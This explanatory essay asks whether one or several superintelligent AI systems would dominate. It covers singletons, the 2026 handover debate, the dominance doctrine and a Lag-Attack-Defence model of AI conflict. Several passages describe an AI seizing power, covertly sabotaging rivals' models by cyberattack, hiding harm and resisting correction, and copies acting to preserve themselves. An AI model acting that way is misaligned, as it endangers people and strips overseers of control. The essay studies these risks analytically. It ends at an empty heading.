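# Several Rival Superintelligent AI Systems or One: How Their Mistakes and Conflicts Would Play Out

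## What it would mean for several AI systems to run the world

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best people at nearly every mental task. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, defines it more broadly as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. The leading AI companies say they want to build machines that can do whatever a person can do, and Bensinger and colleagues expect superintelligence to follow quickly once such machines exist. People would then have to decide whether to keep the systems as advisers and tools or let them run things like budgets, laboratories, courts and armies.

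In the second course, which writers on AI call a hand-off or handover, people give AI systems lasting authority over major decisions. The authority has to be lasting to count as a hand-off, since people already delegate a good deal. In November 2026 Axios reported on staff at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, who favoured surrendering some decision-making power to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, replied that of course some of it would go to AIs, and gave his own coding session with Claude as an example. But he can close that session. People cannot easily take back a hand-off, perhaps because the systems would resist, or perhaps only because by then nobody else knows how to do the job.

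Several companies, in more than one country, are building advanced AI systems at the same time, so people could just as well hand authority to five systems or five million as to one, though most discussion of a hand-off pictures a single recipient. No AI system holds this kind of authority today, so the debate over how many would hold it rests on definitions and arguments.

### One agency at the top, or several

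The usual word for the one-ruler outcome is "singleton". Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) applied it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. By his definition, this agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Even a government that ruled the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

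The definition does not require a machine or a tyrant. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so could a democratic world republic whose citizens choose its goals. Bostrom even counts a moral code, provided that its followers favour one another and can detect and punish cheats well enough that everyone else finds it in their interest to join. He does not mention treaties, but a treaty that bound every power and included the means to enforce its terms would qualify for the same reason. All of these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, for example by preventing anyone from building a weapon that the agency at the top has banned.

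A superintelligent machine counts as a singleton if no other entity can threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom imagines one that is almost undetectable in daily life and only enforces certain background conditions, such as security, while the inhabitants pursue their own goals. A world run by a singleton could therefore look like a free society with many people and many disagreements, and the difference would show only when someone challenged the singleton.

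In a multipolar order, by contrast, several independent agents hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest, as is roughly true of states today. One of Bostrom's cases blurs the distinction between this and a singleton. If all sufficiently advanced agents came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would count those values and everyone who holds them as one agency, and the world as a singleton, even if no agent had conquered another. On this reading, ten superintelligent systems from rival companies that all wanted the same things would be a singleton. This is a very broad use of "agency", because the ten could still disagree about the facts or distrust one another's reports, and one could make a mistake that the others would not. For thinking about mistakes and wars, it is safer to count them as ten systems and ask separately how alike they are.

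A system is "aligned" if its goals fit what people want from it, and "misaligned" if they do not. This definition leaves open which people, which is easy to overlook with one system in charge but has to be settled when there are several. If two hostile governments each built a system with exactly the goals that government wanted, both systems would be aligned with their makers, yet they would be enemies. Even if every laboratory succeeded at alignment, that alone would not guarantee that the resulting systems got along.

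### What to count

"Several AI systems" can refer to the companies that build them, the models those companies train, or the running copies of each model. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. A company can load the same file onto as many computers as it can pay for, and each running copy does its own job. Only a handful of companies are near the front of the field, but the number of copies could run into the millions.

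Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, estimates that a few companies with a few models each would amount to about ten minds. Counting models rather than copies makes sense because copies of one model have the same weights, so they start with whatever goals and blind spots training left there. If an argument persuades one copy to make a bad decision, it will probably persuade the others too. Asking a thousand copies for their opinions is therefore much closer to getting one independent opinion than a thousand.

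But the right unit to count depends on the question. As long as companies can retrain their models and switch them off, the company is the natural unit for asking who holds power, so three models under one management count as one power. That reason weakens after a hand-off, because the models may then run the company.

The number of sides in a conflict is harder to estimate. Copies of one model would ordinarily be on the same side, but this depends on the model's goal. If the goal concerns the world, such as keeping the electricity grid running, all the copies share it and have no reason to fight. But if the model's goal is to keep itself running, each copy would be trying to preserve only itself, and the copies may compete for the same computers. Copies that spend years in different jobs, with different memories and clients, could also develop different goals. Ten is therefore a reasonable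 middle figure, but the number could be closer to three if each company's models act together, or very large if individual copies act independently.

### A handful or a multitude

What a world run by several AI systems would be like depends on how many there are. With ten powerful systems, each can keep track of all the others. It can threaten a particular rival, bargain with it, or join a third system against it, and one betrayal can change every system's position. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, suits such a world well. The history of great powers is also a rough comparison, since statesmen have long had to reason about four or five specific opponents.

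In a world of many millions of independent AIs, hardly any single one matters. Economics and evolutionary biology offer the better tools for understanding this world, because prices and selection largely determine what happens in it. An AI that copies itself whenever it can afford the hardware will soon outnumber one that does not, whatever the makers of either intended, and the population could keep growing until it ran short of energy or chips. People in a world with only a few AIs would have most to fear from a war or coup among them, while people in a world of millions would have to worry about a slow drift, chosen by no participant, towards whichever sort of AI multiplies best.

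The AI industry in its present form suggests a future between a handful of AI systems and a multitude, with a few models each running as an enormous number of copies. A person who predicts "a few AIs" and a person who predicts "billions of AIs" may therefore be describing the same future. Whether such a world behaved like a handful or a multitude would depend on whether the copies kept to their model's common goals. Nobody knows whether they would, because these systems do not yet exist.

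### Where the idea came from

In a 2005 note based on informal remarks he had published in 2002, Bostrom defined a singleton and set out the "singleton hypothesis", that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form one. He considered the question open but thought the hypothesis "more likely true than not". Part of his reason was historical. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states and nation states, and more recently to regional alliances and international bodies. If that trend continued, it would eventually produce a single unit.

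The trend toward larger political units is real, but it is weak evidence that a singleton will form. In thousands of years it has never produced a single unit, and the last step differs from all the earlier ones because tribes and cities often united against an outside enemy, which a united world would not have. Bostrom also thought that better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI itself might help a singleton to form, while wider use of cryptography might hinder the kind that depends on strong central control. He raised the possibility that one agency could gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI and use it to stop everyone else from catching up.

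Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was the main early voice for a world of many competing minds. Bostrom's note cites Hanson's 1998 paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons", which models a race to colonise space. With no singleton to restrain them, the colonists burn up the resources they are racing to claim. Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of "ems", human minds that engineers have copied from brains into computers. Ems can duplicate themselves cheaply, so their numbers rise until wages fall close to the cost of running one more. Hanson thought such a multitude both likely and, on balance, tolerable.

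Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) came out between those two works and has a chapter called "Multipolar scenarios". Much of that chapter also deals with the multitude. Bostrom asks what happens to human wages and savings when digital workers cost only as much as making a copy, and then whether such a world would later turn into a singleton, by treaty or otherwise. The small group of rivals, Kokotajlo's ten or so minds from a few companies, got less attention in this early writing than either extreme. Of the three cases, it is the closest to the AI industry of 2026.

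### The hand-off debate of late 2026

In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander published "Against Against Handover" on his site Astral Codex Ten, and within weeks a dispute that had mostly stayed among AI researchers reached the general press. Alexander separates two views that critics tend to lump together. Successionism holds that AI should succeed people as ruler of the Earth even if that means overriding human interests. Handoverism holds that people should keep putting their own interests first, and that putting aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. He finds handoverism plausible and offers five versions of it. An investor's newsletter (Parekh 2026, in *AI*) lists them in order as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

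Only one of the five names, A Parliament of Angels, suggests several AIs in charge together. Under Bostrom's definition, any such arrangement could be either a singleton or multipolar. If the parliament's decisions bind everybody, including its members, then the parliament as a whole is the single agency at the top, and the world is a singleton even if the members often disagree. If a member that loses a vote can ignore the result, and the others cannot make it comply, then the world is multipolar and the parliament is a place to talk. Calling the members angels also assumes that they mean well. Well-meaning members can catch one another's errors of judgement, but this assumption skips the much harder question of what the parliament does about a member that only pretends to mean well.

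The version called God drew most of the criticism. In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reads Alexander as favouring this version, in which people build a godlike AI, become satisfied that it is fully aligned, and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI is fully aligned. She also asks what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity is supposed to have consented. She complains that concrete accounts of a handover are rare, and names *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent figures in AI safety, as the most concrete. She estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, and thinks the share is higher among core staff inside them. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published this, so the figure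 is an impression from conversations rather than a poll result.

Her doubt about verification bears more on the choice between one AI and several than her objection about consent does. If people cannot judge a mind far above their own, they might do better with several such minds that report on one another, at least so long as the minds do not collude. Adding more AIs does not address consent, because people would still not have agreed to obey them. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) objects to the same passage of Alexander's under the subtitle "No man is a singleton".

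An earlier essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defends hand-off. It argues that what matters most in a system of decision-making is the quality of its decisions, more than whether the public has a say in them. It adds that the future will probably fall far short of the best by default, and that a hand-off only needs to do better than that default. People committed to democracy will reject the first premise. For anyone who accepts it, the choice between one AI and several becomes the practical question of which arrangement makes better decisions, and the answer could favour either.

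On 25 November, Axios described surrendering some decision-making power to superintelligent AI as a common view inside Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said his essays constantly stressed the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, contrasts this denial with an old Anthropic slide that presents a vision of "utopia ruled by god in a box". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, infers support for a handover from Amodei's writings and from blunter statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz, who dislikes the idea of a handover as much as they do, reviewed the record and found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. His finding is the better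 evidence about Amodei's stated view, but it doesn't show what Amodei's colleagues think or what the company would do under pressure.

Supporters and opponents of AI running the world mostly assume a single system. The slide shows one god in one box, and Williams defines handoverism as giving control to "some sort of all-powerful AI". Parekh, by contrast, expects billions of AIs working for eight billion people, and offers this as an answer to those who want one or two AIs to run things. He may well be right about the number of running copies, but that would settle little, because billions of copies could come from only ten distinct models.

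A more serious proposal for several systems comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control. In Mowshowitz's account, Barak would use AI to monitor and control other AI, and would keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones so that no misaligned system became capable enough to endanger the world. The plan can work only if there are several systems and the aligned ones keep their lead. Mowshowitz thinks highly of Barak's post but doubts the plan would succeed. Even on Barak's own terms, it requires a cap on the rate of AI progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

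Mowshowitz concludes more broadly that every alternative to a handover he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. He says the AI companies know that a handover is deeply unwanted and have nothing better to offer. He is judging plans published by December 2026, so a better one may exist, and he says it would be really good for someone to find it.

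### Two meanings of "mistake"

Barak's plan assumes that some AI systems will turn out badly, which can happen in two ways. Their builders may give them the wrong goals. Bensinger and colleagues consider this very likely for any superintelligence, and expect human extinction if researchers build one with anything like present methods. Or a system with good goals may still misjudge a situation. It might approve a medicine that does slow harm, or mistake a neighbour's military exercise for an attack. Superintelligence makes such errors rarer on problems that people can solve, but a system in charge of the world would also face problems that no one has solved.

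Harm caused by an AI's mistake can at first look the same as harm caused by an AI with the wrong goals. If an AI floods a valley, the people downstream cannot tell from the flood whether it miscalculated or did not care. Afterwards, a system with good goals has reason to learn that it was wrong and will help repair the damage, while a system with the wrong goals has made no mistake by its own standards, so it has reason to hide what it did and to stop anyone from changing it.

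Other AI systems can help when one system makes a wrong judgement or has the wrong goals. To correct a wrong judgement, they need to see what the first system missed and say so in time. If the system's goals are wrong, the others must not only see the problem but also be willing to act and strong enough to win, and their own goals must not have gone wrong in the same way.

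## Whether the first superintelligence would shut out the rest

Several AI systems can correct one another's mistakes only if the first to become superintelligent lets the others keep operating. It might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower every rival, and use it to shut down the other projects. One AI would then be in charge of the world, however many companies had tried to build superintelligence.

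*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from people who expect roughly this outcome, that the first superintelligence would shut out the rest, and names their view the dominance doctrine. It consists of four claims: one developer gets ahead, self-improving AI widens the lead, greater capability turns into military or economic power, and the leader uses that power before anyone catches up. In this form, the argument works only if all four are true. Someone who gave each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the conclusion only about a 41 per cent chance.

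### From a small lead to overwhelming power

Some developer will be first and will almost certainly have a lead, but it is less clear how long that lead will last. When many projects work on the same problem, one is usually close behind the leader. The lead could still be long if AI ability grows in unpredictable jumps and the next developer has to wait for a jump of its own.

The argument for a widening lead assumes that AI systems will do most AI research. The pace of progress would then depend on how good those systems were rather than on human researchers. Shortages of chips or electricity might still slow progress, but believers in the doctrine expect AI to help with those too, for example by designing more efficient chips. A developer that reached this stage first would pull further ahead every month. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote,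 thinks that in a rapid "intelligence explosion" a lead of "mere months could be decisive". Anthropic went further in an old pitch to investors, saying that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

Capability could turn into power in many ways. Amadori and colleagues list new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, drone swarms, automated factories and cyberattacks that leave an enemy unable to retaliate. Drones and interceptors would take much longer than cyberattacks because they need factories, which need metal and electricity. A company that wanted to buy up all the chips or persuade a government to ban its rivals would have to wait for revenue or elections. If the lead is only a few months, software is the most likely weapon. The leading AI could break into a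 rival's computers and delete its models or, less visibly, put small faults into the code that trains them. How easily such a short lead turns into power therefore depends a great deal on how hard computer networks are to defend.

The leader must also want to use its power. Power helps with almost any goal, so many writers expect capable AI agents to seek it whatever they ultimately want. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines this idea using decision theory, with a model agent that has randomly chosen goals and always picks the action that serves them best. He finds some truth in the idea, but in many situations nobody could rank the agent's options by how much power they give without already knowing its goals, so the idea often predicts little. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, as a superintelligence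 with a decisive lead would. The result therefore supports this step of the argument better than it supports general worries about power-seeking AI. But it assumes random goals, while developers try to train particular goals into their systems, and Tarsney leaves open how hard it would be to train out a tendency to seek power.

Even an AI with no wish for power could give its owners a decisive advantage. The dominance doctrine assumes that the builders keep control of their superintelligence and force everyone else to stop. Some of its adherents hope that force will not be necessary. Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer China and others a deal once it was clearly winning. The United States would stay out of their affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept limits on who may build it. If the leader could enforce the terms, this arrangement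 would also be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned the argument into a small mathematical model, in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem: whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. The model has two AIs, both able to plan strategically and inclined to seek power. The first tries to disable the second permanently, and the second tries to get its defences ready in time. Intelligence, computing power and money matter only through their effect on four lengths of time:

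- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) runs from the start of the first AI's takeoff to the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long an AI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out a defence.

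Count from the start of the first AI's takeoff. Its attack comes after TT + AT. The second AI starts later, so its defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. The first AI prevails if its attack comes before the defence is ready:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time is on both sides and cancels out, which leaves:

AT < LT + DT

So the result is the same whether takeoff lasts one week or ten years, provided that it lasts equally long for both AIs. This is surprising, because people who disagree about whether there will be a single winner often disagree about the speed of takeoff. In practice the two questions are probably connected, since whatever made takeoff fast would probably shorten attacks and defences too.

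The condition can also be written as LT > AT − DT, which means the first AI wins if its lead is longer than the extra time an attack takes compared with a defence. If attacking is as quick as defending, a lead of one hour is enough. The leader does not have to widen its lead, so the model does not depend on one of the dominance doctrine's four claims.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which, if the unit is days, the first AI needs 100 days to attack, and the second needs 50 days to build a defence but is 51 days behind. The attack comes one day before the defence is ready. If a shortage of computing power made both take 50% longer, the attack would take 150 days and the defence would be ready after 126, so the second AI would survive. If both AIs instead worked ten times faster, the attack would take 10 days and the defence 5, and any lead of more than five days would be enough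 to win. A lead of a given number of days therefore becomes more dangerous to those behind as AI systems get faster.

### Putting probabilities on it

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest two ways of working with guesses. The simpler way is to consider only how the times rank by length. Lag, attack and defence can rank in six orders, and in four of them a single winner is certain, because the attack takes less time than at least one of the other two alone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine, for example, someone confident that the lag will be months, that attacks and defences will take days, and that a defence will take about half as long as an attack.

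| Order, longest first | Result | Probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| LT > AT > DT | Single winner | 0.70 |
| LT > DT > AT | Single winner | 0.20 |
| DT > AT > LT | Single winner | 0.01 |
| DT > LT > AT | Single winner | 0.01 |
| AT > LT > DT | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |
| AT > DT > LT | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |

The four cases in which the first AI is certain to win have a combined probability of 0.92. This is a minimum, because the first AI can also win in the other two. For example, if the attack takes 10 days, the lag is 6 days and the defence takes 5, the attack takes longest but still finishes a day before the defence is ready. The 0.92 is not a forecast, because it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the lag lasts months and the attack takes days. Someone who expected attacks to take a year would get a far lower number from the same table.

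It is more precise to give each time a probability distribution. Suppose that lag time (LT), attack time (AT) and defence time (DT) are independent and each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 3 days. Suppose also that the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 10. Then LT + DT − AT has an average of −5 days and a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 9), or about 5.2 days. The first AI wins when this quantity is above zero, which happens about 17 per cent of the time. If the defence averages 20 days instead of 10, the average becomes +5 days and the first AI wins about 83 per cent of the time.

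If the defence takes ten days longer to prepare, a probable survivor becomes a probable loser. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own examples are more lopsided. With a lag of 60 days, an attack of 6 and a defence of 3, a single winner is practically certain. With a lag of 15, an attack of 30 and a defence of 3, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 per cent. These figures are less informative than they look, because choosing a standard deviation of a few days requires knowing a good deal about a kind of war that nobody has fought. With standard deviations of 10 days, the 17 and 83 per cent above would become roughly 39 and 61.

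### The shape of takeoff

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the shape of the takeoff also matters. He imagined an AI that takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, with nine slow months followed by three fast ones. The project building it has a six-month lead, so when it reaches strong superintelligence, its nearest rival is still three months away from the fast stretch. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

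In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, the shape makes no difference because a finished defence stops any attack, however clever the attacker. The disagreement hardly matters for Bostrom's own numbers, because with a six-month lag the model also gives a single winner unless attacking takes six months longer than defending. It matters more in a close race, where the second AI may have its defences ready but face an attacker that has since become far more capable. Treating those defences as perfect seems too generous, so Bostrom probably has the stronger argument here. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein regard the question as open.

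### The eight assumptions

Perfect defence is one of eight assumptions in the simple model:

1. Fixed roles: the first AI can attack or get on with its other goals, and the second can defend or get on with its other goals.
2. Automatic behaviour: the first attacks as soon as it can, and the second defends as soon as it can.
3. Positional awareness: both know which of them is ahead.
4. Two agents: there are no other AIs.
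5. Deterministic outcomes: an attack succeeds if, and only if, the target has not completed a defence.
6. One round: neither side gets a second try.
7. Private deliberation: each decides without knowing what the other has decided.
8. No bargaining: the two cannot avoid the conflict by making a deal.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four. Without automatic behaviour, the leader compares what it could gain with what it could lose. If p is the probability it gives to success, it attacks when:

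p × (value of winning − value of not attacking) > (1 − p) × (value of not attacking − value of failing)

At p = 0.92, the leader would hold back only if it stood to lose at least 11.5 times as much by failing as it would gain by winning. Retaliation or the loss of trade might do that much harm, but without a heavy penalty, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack. They also expect the second AI to defend itself even when it has only a small chance of finishing in time, because if it ends up permanently disabled, it will be no worse off for having tried.

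Letting both AIs choose between attack and defence changes less than one might expect. The leader has little reason to defend, since a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defence. The trailing AI could attack a defending leader successfully only if LT + AT < DT, and the leader may attack first.

Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. An AI that does not know its position has to allow for the chance that it is behind. If it is, its attack is less likely to work, and a rival's may already be under way. Both considerations favour defence. A developer that publishes its exact progress might therefore make an attack more likely, because the leading AI could learn that it is ahead.

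Adding more AIs also favours defence. The leader has to beat every other AI to end up alone, and it has to divide its resources among several attacks. If it had an 83 per cent chance of beating each of four rivals, and these chances were independent, it would beat all four only about 47 per cent of the time. The chances would not be fully independent, because rivals running the same software could all fall to the same attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore count differences between AIs as a protection.

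They treat the other four assumptions more briefly. They suggest replacing the deterministic outcomes with formulas from the economics of war. In one, the leader's chance of winning is C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ), where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power each side uses in the fight and m sets how much an advantage counts. A leader that uses twice as much computing power wins two times in three if m is 1, and eight times in nine if m is 3. Relative strength matters in this version, so the shape of takeoff matters again, as Bostrom thought. They doubt bargaining would help an AI that is behind, because the leader could accept its concessions and attack anyway. But if the two had much to gain from trade, the leader might keep to a deal, and both could survive.

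Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would prefer several AIs to survive, partly because of a thought experiment in which each new AI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned. They want engineers to find and fix weaknesses in their systems early, which would give defenders a head start. They are more hesitant about encouraging extra AI projects, which would shorten the lags between them but make it harder for people to agree not to build such AIs.

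### When a lead runs away

The model is about leads in time, whereas the dominance doctrine is about leads in ability. If two developers follow the same path three months apart, they stay three months apart however fast they progress. The gap in their AIs' abilities may grow, shrink or stay the same, depending on how self-improvement works.

A three-month lead becomes overwhelming only if AI ability doubles in much less than three months. If ability, on some sensible scale, doubles every six months, a developer three months ahead has an AI 1.4 times as able as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the ratio is 8, and if it doubles every week, the ratio is about 8,000.

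Ability doubles at regular intervals only if the returns to self-improvement stay constant, so that an AI twice as able makes progress twice as fast. If returns diminish, the leader's relative advantage gradually shrinks. For instance, if ability grew with the square of time, a developer with a three-month lead would have an AI about 1.8 times as able as its rival's one year after starting, but only 1.2 times as able after three years. If returns increase, each doubling takes less time than the last, and even a tiny lead could become enormous.

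There is some evidence for diminishing returns. Each equal cut in a language model's error rate has required multiplying the resources used to train it. Training methods have also improved at a fairly steady rate while the money and staff behind them grew quickly, so each unit of effort seems to have produced less progress. This evidence comes from research by people, with or without AI assistants, and may not apply to AIs that do the research themselves.

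The time each cycle takes is a more definite obstacle. Training a new top model commonly takes three to six months. An AI that had a brilliant idea in a second would still have to wait for the training run, and a developer with a three-month lead would complete one cycle at most before its rival reached the point where it had started. Faster cycles, or many experiments at once, would need more chips, and chips need factories, buildings and power lines. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, the computing capacity that the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. The current rate is very fast for heavy industry but far slower than doubling every week.

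People who expect very fast improvement reply that an AI may not need a new training run each time. It could learn while it works, as people do, or rewrite the software around the model, such as its memory, its tools and the way its copies divide up a job. Such changes take hours. It might also discover a training method that needs far fewer chips, in which case the present three to six months would only reflect the methods that people happened to find first. Nobody knows how far an AI could improve this way before it had to train a successor. People have had little success making themselves much smarter by improving how they think, but an AI can change much more of itself than a person can.

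Recent results give the faster view a little support. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November 2026, scored higher on Epoch AI's main index than the earlier trend would have predicted. Bogaart and colleagues mention this alongside talk of AI speeding up AI research, and call it "just one data point". Linford (2026) reports in a newsletter item, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, that evaluators found Anthropic's pace had doubled, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence for so large a claim. Even if the pace has doubled, doubling times would still be far longer than a week. With today's methods, a three-month lead looks too short to put the leader beyond catching, but a single discovery could change this, and AI systems may well make it.

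### How close the leading developers are

The leading AI companies were very close together at the end of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with the older Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, up from the previous high of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra.

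Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* that OpenAI released the model on 17 November, eight days after Anthropic released its own. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts the two new models at the top of Epoch AI's index.

Points on the index are hard to convert into time. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. At that rate, Claude Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would equal about two and a half months, yet OpenAI released a newer model eight days later. Developers improve their models all the time but release them in steps, so the size of the lead on any given day depends largely on who released last.

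Open-weight models show how far the rest of the field is behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching its score and its own files becoming public. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model out, the lag had grown to 93 days, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days. These lags rise and fall without a clear trend, which does not fit the idea that leaders pull steadily away.

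Anthropic forecast to its investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 or 2026 would move out of reach in later rounds of training. None has done so so far, but most of those rounds are still to come. The supply of chips could still prove the forecast right. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If AI research comes to depend more on computing power than on human talent, the American companies could pull away from the Chinese ones while staying close to one another.

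### Why close scores do not settle it

The gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to questions they can see. On cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Since software would be the quickest weapon against a rival, the cybersecurity gap matters more here than the three-month gap in general ability.

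The leading companies also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall and held the record in mathematics, but scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167 in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it weak at software engineering. A developer could match its rivals on average and still be well ahead in the skill that turned out to matter, such as breaking into networks or improving AI itself.

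Test scores are a limited guide to what a model can do in practice. Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff, not even the two at the top of its index. In an earlier round, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two best models then available both averaged 65 per cent. The lag in the theoretical model starts when the first AI capable of strategic planning and self-improvement exists, and these results suggest that it has not started yet. Today's gaps are a guide to the future lag only if the race stays as close as it is now.

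The public scores also leave out the strongest systems. As Raschka points out, the companies may have reached their scores earlier with private models. Some stronger models are already in use. For example, Linford reports that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum computing conjecture from 2008. If every company holds back its best model for about the same time, the real gaps are much like the public ones. But if one company waits much longer than the others, it could have a lead that outsiders can't see. A company that meant to use a decisive advantage would have good reason to wait, because its rivals would hurry if they saw the model.

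Even a perfect measurement of the lag would supply only one of the three numbers the model needs. If attacks took a year longer than defences, the second AI would survive a six-month lag, but if they took equally long, a one-day lag would be fatal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that in cybersecurity the attacker has the advantage when both sides spend little. Suppose a system has a hundred weaknesses and each side has time to find one. The defender is safe only if both find the same one, and the chance of that is one in a hundred. The balance may shift towards the defender when it can find and repair nearly all the weaknesses, which a company with a near-superintelligent AI might be able to do.

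The closest thing to a measurement of attack and defence times is an experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 published security repairs for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 worked out the weakness behind each repair and, without human help, built a working attack on six recent versions, at about $1,000 each. The attacks could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a web page. The researchers could not repeat this with the Chrome browser, and stealing files is far less than permanently disabling a rival AI company with guards and backups. But the experiment shows that defence time includes the wait between writing a repair and installing it. In the model of the race, a developer gains as much safety by cutting a week from that wait as by catching up a week.

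## Whether several AI systems would stay separate

If the leading developers stay within a few weeks of one another, or if defences turn out to be quick to build, the first race may end with several superintelligent AI systems. One of them could still pull ahead later, or two could decide to merge. A single system could come to dominate in this way in any year, and it could then stop any rival from arising, which would make the change hard to reverse.

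Several powers can stay separate indefinitely only if the danger of one conquering or absorbing all the others shrinks over time. If that danger stayed at 20 per cent per decade, the chance that several powers would remain after five decades would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, and it would keep falling towards zero. If the danger started at 20 per cent and halved every decade, several powers would have about a 65 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. These figures are illustrative, as nobody knows the real ones.

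### A second transition

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a future where the first advanced machine minds are copied human brains, like the ems in Hanson's book. Many owners could have ems at once, and since ems would think much as people do, only faster, no owner would necessarily have an overwhelming lead. Later somebody, perhaps the ems themselves, would figure out how to build a superintelligence from scratch. Bostrom called this a second transition, and it would give one power another chance at a decisive strategic advantage.

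Any period of slow progress followed by a sudden advance could have the same effect, even though the leading AI companies are not copying brains. Several superintelligent systems might stay roughly equal for ten years until one found a far more efficient way to learn. It could use the discovery on the computers it already had, so its rivals might not be warned by new factories or data centres.

A second transition might be less dangerous than the first because the rivals would be superintelligences with working defences, rather than people. They would also know what kind of discovery to watch for. But they would all work much faster, which would make short leads more dangerous. Much would depend on secrecy, because systems that published their research could copy each other's new methods almost at once.

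### Outgrowing the others

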